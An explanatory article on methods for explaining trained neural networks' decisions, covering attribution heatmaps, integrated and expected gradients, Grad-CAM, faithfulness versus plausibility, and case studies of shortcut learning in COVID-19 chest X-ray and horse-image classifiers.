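# Explaining a trained neural network's decisions: attributions, written explanations, extracted rules and automata

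## What it means to explain a trained network's decision

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. During training, an algorithm changes the weights, example by example, until the function's outputs match the right answers often enough. Such networks sort mail, read X-rays, score loan applications and write text. They output an answer, such as a label, a probability or the next word, without a reason. Explaining a trained network's decision means telling a person, in terms that person can follow, why a particular input led to a particular output. Researchers call this field interpretability or explainable AI.

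*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that the demand for explanations arises because training rewards accurate predictions, while the people who use a model also care about other things. One of its examples is a model that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who could wait would have withdrawn the treatment that produced the pattern, and measuring test accuracy would not have revealed the problem. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018) explains that European Union data protection rules also entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Lipton asked how anyone could prove such an explanation correct and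 not merely appeasing, which remains difficult.

### Why the weights are not a reason

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear step, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. A layer of units computes h = f(Wx + b), where x is the input, W the table of weights, b the constants and f the nonlinear step. The next layer takes h as its input, and so on up to the answer. Without f, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and a reader could read each weight as the fixed importance of its input.

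An invented spam filter, small enough to work through by hand, shows what f changes. It has three inputs, each 1 or 0: P (the word "prize" occurs), L (the message contains a link) and K (the sender is in the address book). Its one unit computes

h = max(0, 2P + 2L − 3K − 1)

and the filter rejects the message if h is greater than 2. A stranger writes: "Act now to claim your prize, follow this link." Here h is 3, and the filter rejects it. Without the word "prize", h would be 1 and the message would pass. Now let the same message come from a friend. With the word h is 0, and without it h is also 0, so the word makes no difference at all. Its weight was 2 the whole time.

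A reader can find this out for one unit by trying all eight possible inputs, but nobody can do that for a network with millions of weights. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observed that researchers know every weight and operation in such a network and still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. They suspect that a short account may not exist, in which case any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a compact set for Go. A network that recognises thousands of kinds of object has stored more detail about the world than a short rule can hold.

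In November 2026 the idea of reading a network's weights directly returned, with a language model as the reader. Takehi and colleagues introduced the term "weight-space programming" in a post from an MIT laboratory, which *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) dates to 2 November. They reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell from a small network's weights which game it had learned to play. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested the reading half of the claim on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He gave it every weight of small image networks, about 125,000 parameters each, as plain text, with no tools and no way to run the networks. Claude did local arithmetic well, and worked out, for instance, that one network's training had stopped after about three steps. It also found that the output layer of networks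 trained on CIFAR-10, a standard photo collection, separates vehicles from animals. But it also named CIFAR-10 as the training data for networks trained on pictures of fast food. When Ahmed reordered the classes, it still found the split but was wrong about every pair of classes it interpreted.

These were mostly single runs, and Ahmed does not claim to refute Takehi's report. A replication, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), reports that frontier models can read input layers, which is a narrower ability than following a computation from end to end. Even knowing what a network is for does not explain why it rejected a particular message.

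### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

Some models, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree, need no separate explanation because a person can follow the model itself. Lipton calls this property transparency and contrasts it with post-hoc explanation, an account produced after training for a network that was not designed to be readable.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that people should use only readable models for decisions that can seriously harm someone. A post-hoc explanation is usually a second model that approximates the original. If it matched the original completely, nobody would need the original, so it must be wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. She also denied that readable models have to be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful data. COMPAS, a proprietary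 score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, takes in more than 130 factors, but by her account a model of three rules about age and past crimes predicts re-arrest equally well.

As she grants, this argument is harder to make for images and free text. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, also raise the practical objection that most firms cannot develop a custom readable model and use a ready-made network instead. The label "readable" doesn't guarantee much either. A neural module network, for example, turns a question into a short program (find the numbers, filter them, take the largest). Anyone can read the program, but each step is an opaque network that may not do what its name suggests. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that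 needs the same testing as any post-hoc method.

### Four forms of explanation

An attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. One way to get the scores is to remove one part at a time and record how far h falls. In the stranger's message, "prize" and the link each score 2, while "act", "now" and the rest score 0. The sender also counts, since h falls by 3 if the stranger is in the address book. Colouring the words by their scores produces a heatmap.

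A written explanation is a sentence such as "The message offers a prize and a link, and the sender is a stranger." A second program usually writes it, or the network itself does if its output is text.

Rules are written as conditions, such as IF the message contains "prize" AND a link AND the sender is not in the address book, THEN reject. Such a rule is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network and that a person can run by hand. This rule makes the same decision as the filter on all eight inputs.

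An automaton is a machine with a finite number of states that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and then accepts or rejects it. For strangers' mail it needs four states: neither item so far, "prize" only, a link only, and both. Most words don't change the state, and the machine rejects a message only if it ends in the state "both". Automata suit networks that process their input in order, such as recurrent networks, which carry a memory from each symbol to the next.

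*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) distinguishes ten forms of explanation for language networks, including the training examples that most influenced an answer. It ranks them roughly by abstraction, with scores for particular words at the low end and sentences and rules higher up. The more abstract forms are easier to understand but may reflect the network's behaviour less accurately. A printout of all the weights would be the least abstract.

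### Scope and access

The scores for "prize" and the link are a local explanation, which covers the network's output on one input or on inputs close to it. A global explanation has to hold for every input the network may receive, as the rule above does for the little filter. Local scores may not hold for other inputs. For example, the score of "prize" drops from 2 to 0 when the message comes from a friend. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel in an image may likewise produce a very different heatmap. A rule can also be local if it is written for a single decision. Local explanations tend to be more accurate than global ones, as Ras and colleagues note, but a person who has read fifty of them must still guess what the network will do with a new input.

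Methods also differ in the access they need to the network. Black-box access only allows querying the network for outputs, while white-box access also includes its weights and intermediate values. The removal scores above need only queries, one for each word removed. With white-box access, one can approximate the scores of all the words in a single forward and backward pass by computing the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. A rejected applicant or a journalist rarely has white-box access. Even a simple model can be inaccessible because it is kept secret, which is why Rudin uses "black box" both for functions too complicated to understand and for proprietary ones.

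### Faithfulness, plausibility and fidelity

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the network does to reach its output, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Many researchers had conflated the two, though an explanation can have either property without the other.

Suppose the filter's maker trains a second network on reasons people have written for rejecting mail, and for the stranger's message it generates "Rejected because it pressures the reader to act at once." Most readers would accept that explanation, but the filter has no input for urgency, and h is still 3 without "Act now". Jacovi and Goldberg use this kind of text generator as their example of explanations that are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case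 when, for example, a judge relies on it to understand a score that predicts reoffending.

An explanation can also be true of the network but hard for people to believe. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) took a network that answers questions about a paragraph and repeatedly deleted the least important word of the question, as long as the answer stayed the same. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did". The network still gave the correct answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. It is therefore true of the network that, given this paragraph, the word "did" is enough to get this answer, but almost nobody would believe that without seeing the experiment. This explanation is faithful only in a limited sense, because it describes what suffices for the output. Heatmaps of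 full questions generally highlight different words from the ones that survive the deletions.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot measure faithfulness, because if they knew how the network worked, they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar objection to comparing an explanation with the parts of the input that a knowledgeable person says should decide the answer, since a network can be right or wrong for reasons no expert would list. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words whenever the network is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the answer, even though the highlights would misrepresent how the network reached it.

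Fidelity is easier to measure. It is the share of inputs on which an extracted model, such as a rule list or an automaton, gives the same output as the network. The three-condition rule for the spam filter has a fidelity of 100%. Without the link condition, the rule still agrees with the filter on seven of eight inputs. In a real mailbox, where nearly every stranger who mentions a prize also sends a link, it might almost always agree, even though it omits something the filter depends on. In a more serious example from Rudin, a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history alone can be closely imitated by one that uses race, because race correlates with both in the data she has worked with. The imitation closely matches the model's outputs but misrepresents how the model computes them. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted its own model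 to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

Using fidelity to test faithfulness relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Rudin's case is a counterexample. Heatmaps rely on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently. This fails for the spam filter, because "prize" and the link score 2 each, but removing both lowers h by 3, not 4.

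Jacovi and Goldberg accept that an explanation simpler than the network must lose information, so they expect no method to be strictly faithful. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given task or region of inputs. Rudin starts from nearly the same premise and concludes that an explanation that is wrong a tenth of the time deserves no trust. Her objection stands unless a test can pick out the bad explanations, in which case a graded standard is workable.

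### A short history

Research on explaining networks goes back to the late 1980s. For about the first decade, researchers mostly tried to turn small networks into if-then rules or, for recurrent networks, into finite automata. In 1994 Craven and Shavlik treated extraction as a learning problem, in which a second, readable model learns the function that the network computes. In the 2010s image networks grew to millions of weights and heatmaps became the favoured kind of explanation, beginning with gradient maps such as those of Simonyan and colleagues in 2013. In the same decade, researchers trained separate models to write explanations by reproducing human wording. In the 2020s chat systems built on large language models began to give an answer and an explanation in the same text. Their makers trained them on people's judgements of what a good explanation looks like, but, as Madsen and colleagues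 pointed out in 2024, those people had no insight into how the network operates.

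## A COVID-19 X-ray network that relied on marks outside the lungs

In 2020 laboratory tests for COVID-19 were scarce, and several research groups reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a network of this kind to find out what it used to make its predictions. Heatmaps suggested that it used lettering on the X-rays and the position of the patients' shoulders, and editing those features sharply changed its output. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021 (Allen School, 2021).

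### Where the X-rays came from

The earlier groups had taken all their X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and all their other X-rays from another. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this arrangement in their Dataset I. The positive images came from a public repository of 408 X-rays from 262 patients, collected from figures in scientific papers and from websites. The negative images came from a repository of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients at a single American hospital, the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health. A network can use any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the lettering, to predict the label, even if the difference has nothing to do with the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a confounder, and a network that uses one has learned a shortcut.

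The researchers designed Dataset II to be cleaner. Its negative images came from a hospital in Valencia, Spain (96,270 X-rays from 63,939 patients), and its positive images came from several hospitals in the same regional system (1,596 X-rays from 1,015 patients). The same research team had published both image repositories.

The researchers started with a DenseNet-121 already trained on ImageNet, a large database of everyday photographs. Some of the earlier groups had also used this type of network. The researchers gave it fifteen outputs, one for COVID-19 and fourteen for other chest findings, and trained it further on the X-rays. They put all of a patient's images in either the training data or the test data, so the network could not score well by recognising a patient.

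The network performed very well on new images from the sources it had trained on, but it lost half of its predictive performance on images from the other dataset. Networks trained on the Valencia images likewise did well on new Valencia images and worse on the first dataset, although the researchers had expected fewer confounders in X-rays from a single region.

The researchers tested less troubling explanations for the gap. Large networks may pick up confounders more readily than small ones, so they also trained two simpler models, but the gap did not shrink. Figures in scientific papers probably show more visible disease than X-rays of people who merely tested positive, so a COVID-19 label might have meant something different in each dataset. The researchers therefore counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, but the gap remained. Confounders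 were the best remaining explanation, but the researchers could not identify them from the accuracy figures.

In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave explained that research groups publish directions for making their models instead of the trained models, and that chance in training can produce a range of models from the same directions. His team therefore built a representative network and audited hundreds of versions of it, instead of testing the other groups' own networks. The results apply to this way of building a detector, and any particular group's network could have been somewhat better or worse.

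### From gradients to heatmaps

The simplest heatmap scores each pixel by multiplying its gradient by its value. The method fails when the output has saturated, meaning that it has reached a level where more evidence makes no difference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's output equals x up to x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient method gives x a score of 0. But the output is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, and only x can account for the difference because the network has no other input.

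Their own method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of evidence. For photographs they suggest a black image. The method follows the straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x, as if the picture were slowly fading in, and averages the gradient along the way. The score of input i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

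where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. For the one-input network, with a baseline of 0 and x = 2, the path passes through the points 2α. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path, where 2α is less than 1, and 0 on the second half. The average slope is therefore ½. Multiplied by the distance of 2, it gives a score of 1, which is exactly how much the output rose.

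Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. The scores of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), because the rates of change along a path add up to the total change. A computer approximates the integral by calculating the gradient at 20 to 300 points.

The invented spam filter, h = max(0, 2P + 2L − 3K − 1), shows the difference this makes. For the stranger's message with a prize and a link, and a baseline of all zeros, h stays at 0 for the first quarter of the path and then rises with a slope of 2 in both P and L. P and L each score 2 × ¾ = 1.5. These scores add up to 3, the full value of h, whereas the removal scores added up to 4.

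Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) outputs the smaller of two numbers. With the input (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number along the path. Another method, which adds the inputs one at a time and averages over every order, gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective.

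Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) used axioms to choose their attribution method, integrated gradients, because they could not find an experiment that told a faulty network apart from a faulty attribution method. One axiom, sensitivity, requires a non-zero score for an input if changing that input alone changes the output. Another, implementation invariance, requires the same scores for any two networks that always give the same outputs. They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its class that treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offers new sets of axioms that uniquely identify the method.

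With a black baseline, x_i − x′_i is 0 for any black pixel in the input, so the pixel scores 0 even if the network depends on its being black. In the spam filter, K, the address-book input, scores 0 for the same reason, although the decision depends on it.

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, avoid having to choose a single baseline. Their method, expected gradients, averages the scores over many baselines drawn from real data:

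EG_i(x) = average over x′ and α of (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i

Each term needs only one randomly chosen baseline and one random point on the path from it, so the calculation takes little computation. Suppose that half the baselines for the spam filter are empty messages from strangers and half are empty messages from friends. With a friend's message as the baseline, "prize", the link and the sender score 6/7, 6/7 and 9/7. Averaging these with the earlier scores of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 gives about 1.18 for "prize", 1.18 for the link and 0.64 for the sender. The scores still add up to 3, but the sender's is no longer 0.

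Erion and colleagues compared the methods on 18 benchmarks with artificial data, most of which measure how the output changes when only the highest-scoring inputs are kept or when those inputs are removed. Expected gradients came first on 17, though usually by a small margin. On one benchmark it scored 3.73, compared with 3.67 for integrated gradients, 0.10 for the plain gradient and 0.03 for random attributions. Janizek and Lee worked on both expected gradients and the X-ray study, so they used their own method in that study.

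The baselines for the X-rays were COVID-19-negative training images, so each heatmap shows which pixels made the output for one patient differ from the output for a typical negative image. Baselines from the other dataset produced similar heatmaps, so the choice of baselines does not seem to have caused the result.

### Letters, corners and shoulders

The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. They also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the letters or symbols on an X-ray that tell the left side of the body from the right. The style of these markers differed between the source of the positive images and the source of the negative ones. The heatmaps also highlighted arrows and other annotations, which appeared only in the repository of published figures. In the heatmap for one positive X-ray, the bottom corners were brightest, and in another, only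 the diaphragm was bright. Radiologists do not routinely use the image edges or the diaphragm to assess COVID-19, and the researchers thought that these areas reflected differences in how patients had stood for the X-ray.

The researchers also looked for shortcuts by training image-generating networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generators altered the cloudiness of the lungs, a genuine sign of disease, but they also frequently added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The original classifier reliably predicted the opposite class for the altered images, so it must depend on something the generators changed. Because the generators changed the lungs and the markers together, this experiment cannot show which of the two mattered.

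Next, the researchers swapped only the laterality markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. They measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the network assigns to COVID-19. The swap raised the negative image's log odds by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered the positive image's by 5.63, which divides them by about 280. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. According to their reported p-values, no random patch lowered the positive image's output as much as the marker did, and four raised the negative image's output more than the marker did.

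They tested the shoulders in a similar way. The shoulders tended to reach the top edge in positive images and lie slightly lower in negative ones. Moving the shoulder region of a negative X-ray up into the top corners raised the network's log odds of COVID-19 by 6.57, multiplying the odds by roughly 700. The heatmap highlighted the shoulders only after the move.

The heatmaps alone could not have established that the network used the markers, because an attribution method might highlight small, sharp, bright letters in any X-ray. Editing an image can also mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the output may change simply because the edited image is unlike those the network was trained on. The random patches address that worry, since they made equally odd images and nearly all had a smaller effect. Oddness also doesn't easily explain the direction of the change, because a marker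 typical of positive images raised the output while one typical of negative images lowered it. The heatmaps mainly helped by narrowing the search from the whole image to a few regions that a person could edit.

This is good evidence that the explanation was faithful, at least about the markers, even though a person would not have expected a medical network to rely on them. Someone who judged the heatmaps only by their overlap with the lungs, much as studies score heatmaps against regions marked by doctors, might have blamed the heatmaps for a fault in the network.

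It is less certain how much of the network's accuracy came from shortcuts. The edits above involved a single pair of X-rays and one moved shoulder region, and the p-values compare patches within those images. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. They attribute the half that disappeared on new data to shortcuts and argue that some of the remaining half may come from shortcuts that work in both datasets. For example, networks could also tell a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, and differences in positioning carried over between datasets. This makes their conclusion plausible, though they did not measure the share directly. Testing at a second hospital, a common safeguard for medical AI, can therefore miss a shortcut that both hospitals share.

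### A copyright tag on pictures of horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, had already used heatmaps to find a shortcut and edited images to confirm it. The model that used the shortcut was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older kind of image model, though people often retell the case as one about a neural network. The classifier measures edge patterns in many small patches of a photograph, summarises them for eight overlapping areas of the picture, and adds up the results with learned weights. A deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet served as the comparison.

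Both models had to recognise twenty kinds of object in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard benchmark of 9,963 photographs. They did about equally well on horses, with an average precision (a score that rewards ranking horse pictures above all others) of 80.45% for the Fisher-vector model and 81.60% for the deep network. The two models recognised horses in different ways, but these scores don't show that.

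The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output and divides it among the units of the layer before, then divides each unit's share among its own inputs, and so on back to the pixels. The rule for one step is

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j

where R_j is the relevance that unit j has received, z_ij is what input i contributed to unit j, and the sum over k adds up all contributions to that unit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier's total for "horse" includes 3 from a corner with a copyright tag, 1.5 from a hurdle and 0.5 from the horse itself, and that a constant of −1 lowers the sum from 5 to 4. The output to divide is 4. The corner gets 3/5 × 4 = 2.4, the hurdle 1.2 and the horse 0.4, and these shares again add up to 4. Further steps pass the corner's 2.4 down to its small patches and then spread each patch's share evenly over its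 pixels, which is why the Fisher-vector heatmaps look coarse.

In the real heatmaps, the deep network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector model's was concentrated in the lower left corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a copyright tag there, and then similar tags in about a fifth of the benchmark's horse pictures. The tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. When they erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher-vector model no longer recognised the horse, but the deep network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher-vector model classified the car as a horse.

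The researchers named this behaviour after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. They think the Fisher-vector model was prone to the shortcut partly because it treats each area of the picture separately, which makes a mark that always sits in the same corner easy to learn. The deep network had the advantage of having learned from ImageNet, a larger and more varied set of photographs that includes zebras and chestnut horses.

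Sundararajan and colleagues object to layer-wise relevance propagation because it violates implementation invariance: it can produce different heatmaps for two networks that always give the same output. Suppose one network outputs x₁ + x₂, and another first computes u = x₁ + 2x₂ and v = x₂ and then outputs u − v, which is equal. Under a common version of the rule that counts only positive contributions, the input (1, 1) gets scores of 1 and 1 in the first network. In the second, the rule assigns the whole output of 2 to u, then divides it into about 0.67 for x₁ and 1.33 for x₂.

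Defenders of relevance propagation reply that gradients measure something different. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the two methods on a network that had learned to play *Breakout*, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. Relevance propagation highlighted the ball. The gradient highlighted the area around it, which they interpret as where the ball would have to be to change the network's output most. The gradient also missed the tunnel that the network digs through the side of the wall, even though the tunnel is central to its strategy. This dispute matters little for the copyright tag, because the edited pictures confirmed the shortcut regardless of whether the scoring rule is sound.

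### Searching for shortcuts on a larger scale

A person who inspects heatmaps one at a time will miss things. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, which computes the heatmaps for a whole class of images, shrinks them to the same size and groups similar ones automatically, so that a person only has to examine a few groups. It found four groups among the Fisher-vector model's heatmaps for horse images. The heat lay on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the tag in the remaining two, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones.

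The same analysis showed that the deep network also relied on a shortcut. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded other pictures by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures this usually added a strip of plain blue sky, which the network had learned to treat as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all twenty classes by hand. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

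Newer image systems often build on foundation models, which are large networks that learn general features from huge datasets without task-specific labels. A shortcut in a foundation model can pass to every system built on it. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) examines one such model, PubMedCLIP, on COVID-19 X-rays, using a variant of relevance propagation that explains why a model represents two images as similar. The heatmaps showed that the model correctly treated some pairs as similar, but for the wrong reasons. The same analysis also found shortcuts in three general-purpose models, CLIP, SimCLR and BarlowTwins. These models have no list of labels to check against, so a user may discover a shortcut only in a later application.

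Some shortcuts, such as image sharpness, have no location for a heatmap to show. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests X-ray collections directly, using networks that each detect one suspected shortcut. If a sharpness detector separates a collection's positive images from its negative ones better than chance, then sharpness predicts the label. COVIDx, an early public collection from computer scientists, had shortcuts in both sharpness and contrast, while three collections curated by medical professionals had neither. A network that relied on sharpness could still produce a heatmap centred on the lungs, which a radiologist would probably approve.

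*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that shortcuts in chest X-rays are not confined to COVID-19 or to one network design, and that more data does not necessarily remove them. It provides software for checking images before training. In similar advice to Physics World, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that each hospital contribute both positive and negative X-rays, so that a network can no longer infer the label from the source, and that clinicians help identify likely confounders. In their audit, changing the data had made a large difference, while changing the network's architecture had made little.

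## Heatmaps scored against radiologists' markings

DeGrave and colleagues confirmed their heatmaps by editing X-rays, which takes new work for every suspected feature. Medical researchers more often use an easier check. They ask radiologists to outline the disease on each image, then measure whether the heatmap falls in the same place. The outline records expected relevance, the parts of an input that a knowledgeable person says ought to decide the answer. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2022) scored seven heatmap methods this way and compared them with a second group of radiologists. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but it still did worse than the radiologists.

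### How Grad-CAM produces a heatmap

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) explains the decisions of convolutional networks, a common design for images. A convolutional layer slides small filters over the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Early layers detect simple patterns such as edges, and later layers detect patterns more like parts of objects. After the last convolutional layer, many networks combine all the positions, discarding where each pattern occurred. Grad-CAM therefore builds its heatmap from the last convolutional layer, where the features are most meaningful and still have a position.

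The method needs white-box access. It takes the network's score y for one class, such as "fluid around the lung", and computes the gradient of y with respect to every cell of every feature map A^k. It then averages the gradients over each map to get one weight per map:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y/∂A^k_ij

Here Z is the number of cells in the map. A positive α_k means that more of pattern k would raise the score. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values replaced by zero:

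L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

Suppose the last layer has only two feature maps of 4 × 4 cells, and that the sixteen gradients add up to 8 for map 1 and −4 for map 2. Dividing each sum by 16 gives weights of 0.5 and −0.25.

```
feature map 1      feature map 2      heatmap
0  0  0  0         4  4  0  0         0  0  0  0
0  0  4  4         4  0  0  0         0  0  2  2
0  4  6  4         0  0  0  0         0  2  3  2
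0  0  4  2         0  0  0  4         0  0  2  0
```

The hottest cell gets 0.5 × 6 = 3. The bottom right cell gets 1 from map 1 and −1 from map 2, for a total of 0. A program then stretches the grid to the size of the picture.

The real grids are also coarse. In VGG, a widely used image network, the last layer's maps have 14 × 14 cells, so each map covers the whole picture with 196 numbers. The last step also discards evidence against the class. The averaging gives each pattern a single weight, even if the pattern matters more in one place than in another.

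### Hit rate and overlap

The hit rate is the share of cases in which the hottest point of the heatmap lies inside the region that the radiologists marked. Overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), is stricter, because it compares whole areas:

IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

To compute it, researchers must first turn the heatmap into a region by choosing a cut-off. Saporta and colleagues used Otsu's method, which picks the cut-off that best separates the pixels into high and low groups.

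Suppose the radiologist marks the four cells in the bottom right corner of the example above. The peak of 3, in the third row and third column, is inside the marked block, so it counts as a hit. Otsu's method puts the cut-off between 0 and 2 and keeps six cells, three of which are in the marked block. The two regions together cover 6 + 4 − 3 = 7 cells, so the IoU is 3/7, or about 0.43.

The two scores can disagree badly. If the radiologist had marked only the peak cell, as for a small nodule, the heatmap would still score a hit, but the IoU would fall to 1/6. If the radiologist had marked the five other warm cells and left out the peak, the IoU would rise to 5/6, but the hit would become a miss. Saporta and colleagues show real examples of both. One heatmap for fluid around the lung scored a hit with an IoU of 0.078. A radiologist's outline of an enlarged mediastinum, the space between the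 lungs, reached an IoU of 0.682, but the single point the radiologist chose was outside the reference region.

### What the radiologist study found

Saporta and colleagues trained three types of convolutional network (DenseNet121, ResNet152 and Inception-v4) on X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford Hospital. They averaged 30 networks for each combination of network type and heatmap method. The seven methods were Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes.

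Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten findings. Three others drew a second set and marked the most representative point of each finding. The second set's score against the reference is the human benchmark, which is well short of perfect because radiologists disagree.

The comparison covers only X-rays on which the network had also detected the finding. The researchers did this to avoid lowering a heatmap's score because of the network's wrong answer, since the radiologists knew which findings were present. The scores therefore don't cover false alarms and missed diseases, where an explanation would be most useful to a doctor.

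Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 generally performed best among the combinations, so the researchers used it for the detailed comparison. These figures are from their July 2022 preprint, and some differ in the published article. Grad-CAM's average overlap was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where overlap was 76.2% lower and hit rate 65.9% lower. In general, Grad-CAM did worst relative to the radiologists on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places on the same X-ray. A heatmap with only a few hundred cells would match such findings poorly even if the network had relied on exactly the right part of the image.

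Grad-CAM's overlap with the reference was 56.1% higher than the radiologists' for consolidation, in which material fills the air spaces of the lung. Its overlap was also higher for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Both findings can be large and have vague edges, so radiologists probably drew quite different outlines, and a broad highlighted area may match the reference as well as a careful drawing does. Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists' for any finding.

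The network detected support devices, such as tubes and wires, very well, with an AUROC of 0.969 (the chance that it ranks a random positive image above a random negative one). But Grad-CAM's mean overlap for them was 0.163, and its hottest point lay on the device in only 35.7% of cases. So an accurate classifier doesn't guarantee a heatmap in the right place. The heatmaps did tend to be better where the network was more confident.

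### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Saporta and colleagues released their outlines as a dataset called CheXlocalize, which later work such as *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) uses to test language models that accept images. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) applies the same kind of benchmark to 520 findings. The peak of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of them on a DenseNet-121 and 38.1% on a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts the image into patches. Radiologists reached 88.8%.

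The same study also measured hit rates across all marked findings. The DenseNet's hit rate was 0.487 at the hospital used for internal testing, 0.541 at Stanford and 0.327 on X-rays from two hospitals in Vietnam. Results also varied greatly by finding, and the DenseNet's hit rate for an enlarged heart was 0.964 at the internal hospital.

Scores in some other studies are much higher. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) tested a Thai system on 4,549 X-rays that radiologists had annotated. The system's heatmaps found 77.9% of the lesions at an IoU of at least 0.5, with 0.58 false marks per image. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports a mean IoU of 0.72 and a hit rate of 0.91 for Grad-CAM on 912 lung CT images. It also reports that the heatmaps raised radiologists' accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9%,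 but the radiologists always read the scans without heatmaps first, so some of the gain may come from seeing the same scans twice.

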